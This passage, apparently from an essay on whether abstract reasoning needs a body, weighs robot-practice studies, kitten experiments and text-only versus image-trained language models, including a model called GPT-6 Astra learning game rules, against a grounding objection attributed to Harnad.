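Practice improved these robots because movement depends on details that text and recordings mostly leave out, such as how a particular gripper slips on cardboard. Held and Hein's kittens also needed to move before they could guide their paws. Neither result implies that a learner needs physical practice to find an error in a proof.

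The robot studies measured success at folding, pushing and inserting. They did not test whether practice made a model better at mathematics, debugging or other non-physical problems. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that practice on many tasks also improved performance on tasks outside the training set, but those were robot tasks too. Only a direct comparison of how robot practice and software experience affect performance on abstract problems would settle the question.

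The closest evidence concerns images. Chalmers notes that the text-only and image-trained versions of GPT-4 did about equally well on standardized exams, including law exams. He also cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues showing that models trained only on text arranged colours and spatial directions in nearly the same way as models also trained on images. Training on images doesn't involve acting, though, so these results need not persuade a critic who thinks muscles matter.

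GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without a body, which is stronger evidence that a learner can revise abstract ideas without one. Harnad would answer that Astra learned from text written by people with bodies. That is true, and no experiment on a model trained this way can show that abstract reasoning could have arisen in a world without bodies. But a student who learns geometry from a book also depends on other people's experience, and what the student can then work out alone is a separate question.
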